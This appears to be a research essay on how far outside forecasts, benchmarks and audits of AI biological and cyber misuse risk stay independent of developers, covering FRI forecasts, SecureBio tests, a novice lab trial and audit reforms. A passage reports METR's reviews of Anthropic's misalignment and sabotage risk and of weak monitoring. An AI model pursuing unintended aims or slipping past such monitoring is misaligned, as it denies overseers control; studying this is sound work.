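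A drug company sells the product being tested and gains from a good result, so the bias has an obvious direction. The closest parallel in AI is a developer that pays for a test of its own model. A philanthropist has no product to sell, and might fear embarrassment from a false alarm as much as from a missed danger, so it would be a mistake to adjust AI risk figures by 27%.

No one can measure the effect directly yet, either. A reviewer would need about 200 studies with each kind of funding to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 64%, and research on AI misuse is far too new to have produced that many. The lack of a visible pattern so far is therefore not very reassuring.

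A theory about auditors suggests how the bias could work. Philip Tetlock, who later co-founded FRI, set it out in a 2006 paper with Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman. An auditor is supposed to check a company's accounts on behalf of outsiders, but the company pays the auditor and can take its business elsewhere. The four argued that most auditors in this position never decide to mislead anyone, but gradually come to see the client's side of each doubtful question while remaining convinced of their own integrity. They called this moral seduction. They based the argument on psychological research and the accounting scandals of the time, and didn't estimate how much it changed anyone's figures.

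If the theory is right, a grantee who says that Open Philanthropy never gave instructions may be telling the truth and still be biased. An auditor learns what the client wants because the client objects to particular figures. A specialist on one of FRI's panels gets no such reaction from a donor and has little to gain from any one answer. The staff who choose which catastrophe to ask about, write the conditions and pick the headline number have to apply for the next grant, so on this theory bias is more likely to enter through those choices than through the specialists' answers.

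## How the figures have held up as checks on developers

A figure's accuracy does not determine whether it changes a developer's plans, so it is best to ask separately whether the forecasts came true, whether outsiders could repeat or dispute the work, and whether a developer changed anything because of it. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's performance in tests but, in the one large trial available, overestimated it in the laboratory.

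### Forecasts of AI's abilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2025 panel was badly wrong about timing, and not only on SecureBio's virology test. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the specialists expected the abilities in question between 2030 and 2040. By the time FRI published the results, AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

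Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had made the same kind of mistake. The tournament had 172 questions and 169 participants, who were specialists and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Four of these were about how well AI would perform on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For those four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%.

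Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions asked about unlikely events that then didn't happen. Using the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat extending the trend. Someone choosing between a panel's median and the view of its most eminent member should therefore take the median. Any forecast of AI test scores should also include an extension of the trend for comparison.

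In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of recent forecasts, including some from an FRI panel on AI progress that he belongs to. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026. This was more than most of the panel expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better, and that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

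The people with the clearest commercial interest were closest to the truth about the speed of progress, which is awkward for anyone who wants independent estimates. This doesn't mean they are also right about risk. Todd found much smaller errors on questions about AI's effects outside tests. For example, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

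Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario of very fast progress, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Forecasts made only a year ahead have done reasonably well. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%.

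The large miss in that survey was on Cybench, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Cybench is one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's cyber models, so the error matters for estimates of misuse risk. SaferAI is partly protected because its experts estimated the effect of AI at several levels of ability, so when a new model scores higher, a user can look up the estimate for the higher level. FRI's overall forecast of 0.3% for 2028 can't be adjusted this way, because it already includes each panelist's guess about progress.

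### Forecasts of what novices can do with AI

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks involved in making a virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Half of the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models, some without their biological safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

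| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who had been furthest off on AI benchmarks, came closest here, and virologists did worst even though they were the most familiar with the work. FRI warns that the differences between groups are uncertain because the groups were small, but the results are at least a reason not to assume that one kind of expert will be best at every step of a misuse estimate.

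The trial was also small for an outcome this rare. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, as did four of the 77 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. That excludes the gain of about 15 points implied by the median forecasts, but not a doubling of the success rate.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with AI did better at 16 of 17 steps. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that such a trial measures the participants' skill with AI as well as the AI's ability. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment can help a model diagnose it. People who practised for longer might have got more help from the same models.

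AI has helped novices much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts, on tasks relevant to biosecurity. Several SecureBio staff were co-authors. The paper's result is compatible with Active Site's if the hard part for a novice is the laboratory work.

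Correcting the errors about test scores and laboratory work moves a risk estimate in opposite directions. A forecaster might put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.17% without expert-level AI in virology and at 1.5% with it. AI now has that ability, so the forecaster's estimate should be 1.5%. If the trial then convinces the forecaster that the ability adds only a fifth as much risk as it seemed to, the estimate falls to 0.17% plus a fifth of 1.33 percentage points, or about 0.44%. Correcting only the error about when AI would reach expert test scores would leave the estimate at 1.5%, more than three times as high.

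FRI's two surveys suggest that something like this happened. In the earlier survey, the median specialist put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team. By the time of the later survey, AI had done so, but the median forecast was still 0.3%, even before anyone saw the trial results. The later survey also asked about a slightly broader event, which should have raised the forecast. Most of the respondents may have been different people, and some may not have heard about the test score. But experts may also expect to be more alarmed by a milestone than they are when AI reaches it.

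Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Which predictions anyone can score

Nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% a year by waiting to see what happens. A year without an epidemic favours 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of only 1.012 (0.997 ÷ 0.985), so it would take almost 250 such years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and AI will change in that time. One epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, but people might never agree on whether humans had caused it, just as they still disagree about the origin of Covid-19.

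Conditional forecasts are also hard to check because they can be tested only if the condition is met. Even then, nobody finds out what would have happened without it, so the increase in risk, which is the figure that matters for judging a developer, can't be observed.

Forecasters can instead make predictions about the steps between AI's abilities and an attack. Several of these predictions can be checked now or soon.

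| Question | Median or typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will match the best virology team | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Cybench score in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Novices with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks, 2025 | 27% | 5.2% |
| The same in a 2026 repeat | 7% | Open |
| The same in a 2030 repeat | 11% | Open |

The forecast for 2026 will be hard to refute. If the true success rate is 7% and 77 people have access to AI, chance could easily produce a result anywhere from 1% to 13%. Only a much higher result would clearly show that the forecasters had misjudged AI again, this time by underestimating it.

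A forecaster's good record on these questions is a reason to trust their view of the steps, but much less of a reason to trust their final probability. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run catastrophes. Similarly, in the later survey, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial had a median risk estimate of 0.18%, not far below the whole sample's 0.3%.

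### Repeating and disputing the work

FRI's later survey comes closest to repeating its biological forecast, and the median was 0.3% both times. That stability means less given how widely forecasters disagreed in the later survey. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the sample covered a 200-fold range. A developer could therefore find a respectable expert to cite for almost any position.

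The Centre for the Governance of AI's estimate for lone attackers has had some outside scrutiny. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports that six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty. Because they had seen the report's numbers, their agreement is weaker evidence than estimates made without them would be.

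Nobody seems to have rebuilt SaferAI's cyber models independently, not even the ransomware baseline, whose inputs are nearly all public.

### The dispute over the value of forecasting

In 2026 a forecaster who had ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year argued that donors in the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. The forecaster estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it. They could point to lives saved from malaria and hens moved out of cages, the forecaster argued, but not to an important decision that a forecast had clearly improved. In the forecaster's view, donors keep paying because forecasting is part of the movement's culture and feels productive to the people who do it.

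FRI's chief executive replied that FRI's work should be judged as research that measures things for public use, like Epoch AI's, and that the benefits of such research are always hard to trace. He cited FRI's confidential work with AI companies, advice for senior US national security officials, and research at government agencies, but gave few details about any of them.

The best public example he gave concerns a funder. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and the tournament showed that scores on those benchmarks would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. This helped prompt a call for better benchmarks from Coefficient Giving, which cited the tournament in its announcement. But Coefficient Giving is FRI's largest known donor, and an organisation that already pays for forecasts is more likely than a developer to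 act on them.

He also conceded that he had been underwhelmed by how well experts and superforecasters predicted AI's abilities, and that he would have preferred to be able to tell decision-makers whom to trust. He thought forecasts worked best alongside detailed research explaining the reasons for them, but such research often does not exist.

Another commenter objected that even documented influence on a decision would not show that the decision had improved. The objection is fair, and publishing the confidential cases would not fully answer it. A researcher who runs a different forecasting platform suggested that people in the field could pool their non-public cases and describe them privately to an outside observer. That would be an improvement, because so far the main people who have seen FRI's evidence are those who had already decided to fund it.

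The critic has not shown that forecasts are useless to developers. But anyone using a published FRI figure as a check on a developer should treat its effect on developers as unproven, and judge the figure by its method and track record.

### What developers have done with outside work

In their public documents, developers use outside tests more visibly than outside probability estimates. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in documents accompanying major models or in their risk management frameworks. A citation is weak evidence that a test acts as a check, since a developer can report a high score and release the model anyway.

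Anthropic provides the fullest public example of a developer responding to outside evidence. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that, as scores improved, the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. Its evidence includes a chart of Claude's scores rising past expert level on SecureBio's virology test. An outside measurement therefore probably contributed to a costly decision, but it is unclear how much, because Anthropic had many tests of its own and did not say which were decisive.

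Anthropic also responded to a 2023 experiment, evidently RAND's exercise with teams of attackers, that found no significant difference between participants with and without AI. In Anthropic's own trials, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet. Anthropic attributed the different results to improvements in AI since 2023. That is plausible, but refusals could also account for part of the gap, because Anthropic's participants used a version of Claude without safeguards, whereas at least one of RAND's chatbots often refused to help.

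In this case, the outside researchers reported the reassuring result and the developer argued that the danger was greater. This is the opposite of what we would expect if every developer played down risk.

On laboratory work, Anthropic had only an eight-person pilot, which showed no benefit from AI. It said a larger trial, which it was helping to pay for, would be important to its assessment. Active Site's trial, whose results came out in February 2026, fits that description. Anthropic has kept its filters, which is a defensible response to a null result about older models. But this means the trial, though it surprised most forecasters, has had no obvious effect on the company's safeguards.

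Outside probabilities are harder to connect with what a developer publishes. In the summary of findings in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and rated new kinds "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Neither rating comes with a probability, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic accepts FRI's 0.3%, thinks it ten times too high, or has a different event in mind. Anthropic has said that its staff debate the size of the risk and even whether they can estimate it meaningfully, so the wording may reflect real doubt, but it also makes the ratings almost impossible to contradict.

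Timing also limits the effect of outside work. The trial organiser who wrote for METR counted four new leading models released during the study. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, but this trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, and the virology test, which became too easy for AI models within months, cost an estimated $0.4 million.

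The organiser proposed running such trials about twice a year, to check whether the quick tests that developers use before each release still predict anything. A developer could then tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial produced worrying results. That would not work for a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't take it back.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has tried a different kind of check, in which it reads a developer's unpublished evidence and gives a judgment without building a risk model or quantifying the harm. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports cover dangers other than misuse, but they are the best available comparison.

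In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

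Modelling from public data could not have produced that last finding. The review was still fairly limited, because METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions.

METR had far more access for two publications in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,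 to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Greater access gave METR better evidence, but readers can see less of it. An outsider can rework SaferAI's ransomware baseline but has to take much of METR's judgment on trust. Still, METR's reviews visibly affect what Anthropic publishes. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through revisions during METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to change the public version accordingly. But changing a text is much easier than delaying a model, and neither case shows that METR changed a release decision.

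A similar review of biological safeguards might have caught a serious lapse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters had not covered the contractor chats for eleven months. FRI's panel had estimated how much working safeguards would reduce the risk, but its members could not have known whether a particular company's safeguards were on. SaferAI's assumption that safeguards stop no one looks too pessimistic in general, but it described those chats reasonably well.

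### What an outside figure can do now

An outside figure can expose the assumptions behind a developer's wording. FRI's conditional forecast of 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points above its overall forecast. Since the event involves at least 100,000 deaths, that difference corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year from all AI models together. Even if 1.5% is wrong, it is reasonable and useful to ask a developer that calls its own risk "very low" whether its share of such a number would count as very low and, if it rejects the number, which step it disagrees with.

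Measurements can check developers' claims by limiting how large an effect is plausible. Active Site's result makes it hard to argue that the AI of mid-2025 raised novices' success at the core laboratory tasks by 15 percentage points. That limit applies to those models, those tasks and novices with eight weeks to work. The result provides little evidence about experts, who may gain more from AI and need less help to do harm, or about the models that developers have released since.

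Occasionally a measurement contradicts a developer's argument outright. Until recently, a company could argue that its model was safe partly because it knew less than a specialist. Developers of the leading models could no longer argue this once AI had outscored nearly all the virologists who took SecureBio's test. They could still argue that knowledge is not the main obstacle, or that their safeguards work. Active Site's trial lends some support to the claim about knowledge, at least for novices in 2025. The claim about safeguards depends on evidence that developers mostly keep private.

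## Rules that protect independence and whether they work

Six kinds of rule can protect an evaluator or risk modeller from pressure, listed here from weakest to strongest: disclosure, contract terms, internal firewalls, shared standards, pooled funding and access required by law. The weaker rules mostly rely on evaluators to resist pressure, while the stronger ones remove some of it. The best experimental evidence favours removing it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat filed far fewer false reports once factories could no longer choose or pay them.

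### Disclosure, contracts and firewalls

Disclosing a payment or a personal tie informs readers but does not reduce its influence. Disclosure can also come too late, as it did for early readers of the FrontierMath results, who did not yet know of OpenAI's role. Openness about methods is often more useful than openness about donors because it lets anyone see, for example, that a study had no comparison group. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible by default, with enough detail for other evaluators to repeat the work where feasible.

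Contract terms can stop a developer from suppressing a report. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* states that the group keeps the right to publish anything that isn't confidential, and that it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It will delay publishing a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a security flaw, but not to spare a company embarrassment in the market. However, FAR.AI signs confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models, so its right to publish is weakest just before a release, when a warning would be most useful.

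Developers have begun to offer evaluators closer access, but they still negotiate the terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like" privileges, and that tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating such evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with one company, and warns that giving a developer too much control over the evaluators' notes could undermine their independence.

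Contracts protect only the researchers who have them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe a model without the developer's permission may lose access to it or face legal threats. For this reason, some have called for a legal safe harbour. Even a contract with good terms can't oblige the developer to sign another one.

Internal firewalls, like SecureBio's, address the pressure fundraisers can put on the people who write the findings. Finance offers some evidence for this approach. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency, a firm that grades how risky a debt is. The agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The teams may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

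A firewall does not address the other work evaluators do for developers. US law bars accountants from selling certain services to companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar ban on AI evaluators selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Under that rule, SecureBio would probably have to choose between testing models and supplying the lists that developers use to filter training data.

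### AEF-1 and SecureBio's own rules

Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announces the network's launch event, with speakers from SecureBio, RAND and METR. SecureBio helped to write the standard and has adopted it. A RAND researcher's presence at the launch doesn't show that RAND has adopted it too.

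SecureBio explains how it applies each of the standard's five parts.

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Requests a version close to the one for release, and one without safety filters or safety training; reports which versions it got | The developer can refuse |
| Conflicts of interest | Takes no pay that depends on results; discloses funding and other conflicts; allows no developer financial or organisational control over its work | The hope of repeat business, and how much money amounts to control |
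| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and text; shows the developer the report before publication | Testers may soften the wording before the developer sees it |
| Transparent methods | Reports the tests, tools, settings, results and time available | Readers may still lack details that are too dangerous to print |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property; states whether the cuts affect its conclusions | Readers have to trust its account of what it cut |

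The ban on pay that depends on results rules out a bonus for a mild report, but an evaluator on a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract after a harsh one. Evidence from credit ratings again suggests that this risk matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

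The limit on redactions is the most valuable clause for a reader. A developer may point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but has no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. The two are not always easy to separate, since a company might call the share of dangerous requests that a filter misses a security secret when it is also an unfavourable finding. The duty to say whether redactions affect the conclusions helps most in such cases, because it warns readers even when they can't see the number.

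SecureBio adds rules of its own. It keeps holdout questions that it shares with no outside organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other questions. It also puts markers in its tests to help it spot leaks, and bans developers from training on any part of the tests. It reports only overall scores so that developers can't work on particular questions.

Holdout questions are hard to keep secret from the company whose model is being tested. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that evaluators who run a model through its owner's servers send their questions in readable form, and that, as far as its researchers know, no developer has ever handed over a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to protect a test. A team of thirty led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined has proposed a "double blind" method that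 protects both the questions and the model, and has tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Until developers accept something similar for their largest models, an evaluator needs new questions for each important test.

SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context, and it publishes corrections. It does this when it judges publication appropriate, which leaves it some room not to publish. Its critical report on GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that it follows the rule when money is at stake.

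SecureBio names no outside body that checks whether it keeps these promises or penalises it for breaking them. The forum's members wrote the standard that governs them. For now, the main penalty for a member caught breaking it is a loss of reputation.

### STREAM and the quality of reports

Most readers meet an outside test through the developer's own report on a model, and such reports often leave out how the test worked. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list what a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain. Their list includes:

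- the danger the test relates to, and the score that would rule it in or out
- an example question, the number of questions and the grading method
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs
- how the researchers recruited any human comparison group
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them

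If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Outsiders can use the full list to score a report.

STREAM makes selective reporting harder. For example, a developer that tested a model only with its safeguards on would have to say so. But McCaslin and colleagues say that it covers only the reporting, so a developer could complete every item for a badly designed test. It is also voluntary. Two of the eight people who wrote it work at SecureBio, and another, Luca Righetti, co-wrote FRI's biological study. Because of this overlap, STREAM's agreement with AEF-1 about good practice is not independent confirmation.

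### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies as well as single models. Auditors would see confidential records, interview staff, and look at how a company uses AI internally and makes decisions about safety. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much the auditors had to rely on the company's own claims.

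| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on the company's information | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum |
| 2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
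| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A SecureBio test of one unreleased model for one kind of danger would reach level 1 at most. The levels measure how well auditors could check the facts about a company, which is only part of what a misuse risk model needs. A level 4 audit could confirm that a filter worked all year and still contain a poor estimate of how many people want to build a weapon.

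Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would set waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Standard terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would provide the enforcement that AEF-1 lacks. Audit findings would lapse once their assumptions no longer held, such as after a major change to a model. Several people behind the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and Epoch AI, and some of these organizations might gain work from it.

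### Pooled funding and the trial in Gujarat

Pooled funding, unlike standards, addresses the problem that companies choose and pay their own examiners. Gujarat shows how badly this arrangement can work even with good rules on paper. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor each year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories said they paid about $480 for an audit, well below the usual cost of taking the samples, so auditors had presumably never taken some of the readings they reported.

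Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
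4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of factories as over the limit, while repeat measurements found that 59% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

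Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator usually took its most severe measures, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, only when a reading was many times the limit. The size of the average fall is less certain than the drop in false reports. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

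The trial tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay helped. Two years may also be too short to reveal some problems, such as collusion that might eventually have developed between the auditors and the people who repeated the measurements.

### What could carry over to AI

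Payment from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Random assignment would be harder because very few groups can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. If only two are qualified, each can expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client, and auditors would need that time with an AI developer.

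Repeat measurements would work well for test scores. A second team could rerun a randomly chosen fifth of SecureBio's tests, provided developers kept the same versions of their models available. An evaluator who skewed one result would probably not be caught, but if they skewed ten, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of those tests was rerun (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

A repeat check cannot verify a probability of catastrophe. If a second panel disagreed with FRI's 0.3%, no measurement could show which estimate was right, and paying forecasters to match the second panel would reward them for guessing the popular answer. A repeat check could still cover the measurable inputs to the estimate, such as a benchmark score or the average ransom.

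The factories all wanted low pollution readings, whereas AI risk estimates face pressure to be high as well as low. Choosing evaluators at random would not correct an error they all share because they have the same donors or outlook. The factories probably cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them, so more truthful estimates of AI risk would have less effect if no authority could act on them.

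Who controls a common fund matters as much as whether one exists. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into such a fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. But the Forum is the developers' own association, and the developers could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues point to a similar weakness at Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Meta put $130 million into a trust and can't take it back, but the board relies on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a law set the fees and that neither developers nor evaluators govern the fund.

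### Public money and access required by law

A developer's power to exclude critics is the pressure that most worries Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio. A legal right of access addresses it, but few laws provide one. Of the US measures that Kalkar and colleagues list as of October 2026, only one in force as law compels developers to accept outside scrutiny. That law, in Illinois, will require large developers to have annual audits for catastrophic risk from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no body to approve them. California will certify evaluators but does not require developers to use them. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months.

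A legal right to test models would let evaluators publish harsh findings without risking their next test. The law could also specify which version of a model evaluators receive and for how long, which would remove the easiest ways to weaken a test. It would also apply to developers that now invite no outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues add a useful rule that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

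One argument against mandated access is that every additional person who can see a model's weights or the details of its safeguards is another possible source of a leak. Developers prefer to give assessors only the minimum information they need, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). That is reasonable, but the developer should not decide what the minimum is. EU law on large online platforms offers a compromise, in which researchers must show that a request for data is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can propose an alternative. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator settle disputes.

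A mandate could also come before the methods are ready. Demand for audits would rise faster than the supply of people who can do them well, and the law might keep requiring today's tests after they stop being informative. A mandate's reach would also depend on how it defines danger. A draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold would exclude ordinary ransomware, which is the subject of SaferAI's most detailed model.

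The main risk of public funding is that evaluators come to depend on the government. A government may welcome low risk estimates if it wants its own companies to beat foreign rivals, or high ones if it wants more control over those companies. It can also cut an evaluator's budget or classify its results. This risk already exists, since SecureBio and SaferAI work under a European contract and RAND has long depended on US federal agencies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect the body that oversees evaluators from political shifts and funding restrictions.

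Governments can also neglect the work. In Gujarat, the regulator thought the audits were unreliable, so it treated its review of them mostly as a formality. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished because nobody acted on them, but they lost.

Mandating access is easier to justify than paying for all evaluation from taxes, because money, unlike access, can come from several sources. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Combining compulsory fees, public money and donations would make it harder for any one payer to close down a group. The forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends much the same for nonprofit auditors, with no indispensable funder and no board seats for developers. Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, so it would fall well short of the funding standard. Some groups should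 also stay outside any official system. SaferAI can build its cyber models without a government's permission, so it could still publish an estimate that a government disliked.

### A checklist for a published figure

The table applies seven checks to one real figure, the 52.0% that GPT-5.5 scored in SecureBio's assessment using the Virology Capabilities Test.

| Check | Answer for the 52.0% |
|---|---|
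| Who paid, and could the result change the payment? | OpenAI covered the costs. SecureBio's current rules forbid payment that depends on results. |
| Was a larger sum at stake? | Yes. SecureBio's detection division was negotiating a grant of $17.2 million with the OpenAI Foundation. |
| What did the testers have access to? | Two pre-release versions for about a week, with refusals that limited some of the work. |
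| Who controlled the text? | SecureBio, which under its current rules lets a developer identify business secrets but not remove bad results. |
| Could the developer have prepared for the test? | Possibly. SecureBio licenses tests to developers, though it forbids training on them. |
| What is the score compared with? | Virologists answering questions in their own fields, all of whom scored lower. |
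| What does the score leave out? | Laboratory skill, the number of likely attackers, and whether determined users could get past the safeguards. |

The pending grant is the most worrying answer, but it matters more for SecureBio's description of the model's safeguards than for the score, because wording is easier to soften than a percentage. Advance preparation could have changed the score itself, so a reader who wants to rely on the 52.0% should ask SecureBio how GPT-5.5 did on the holdout questions.
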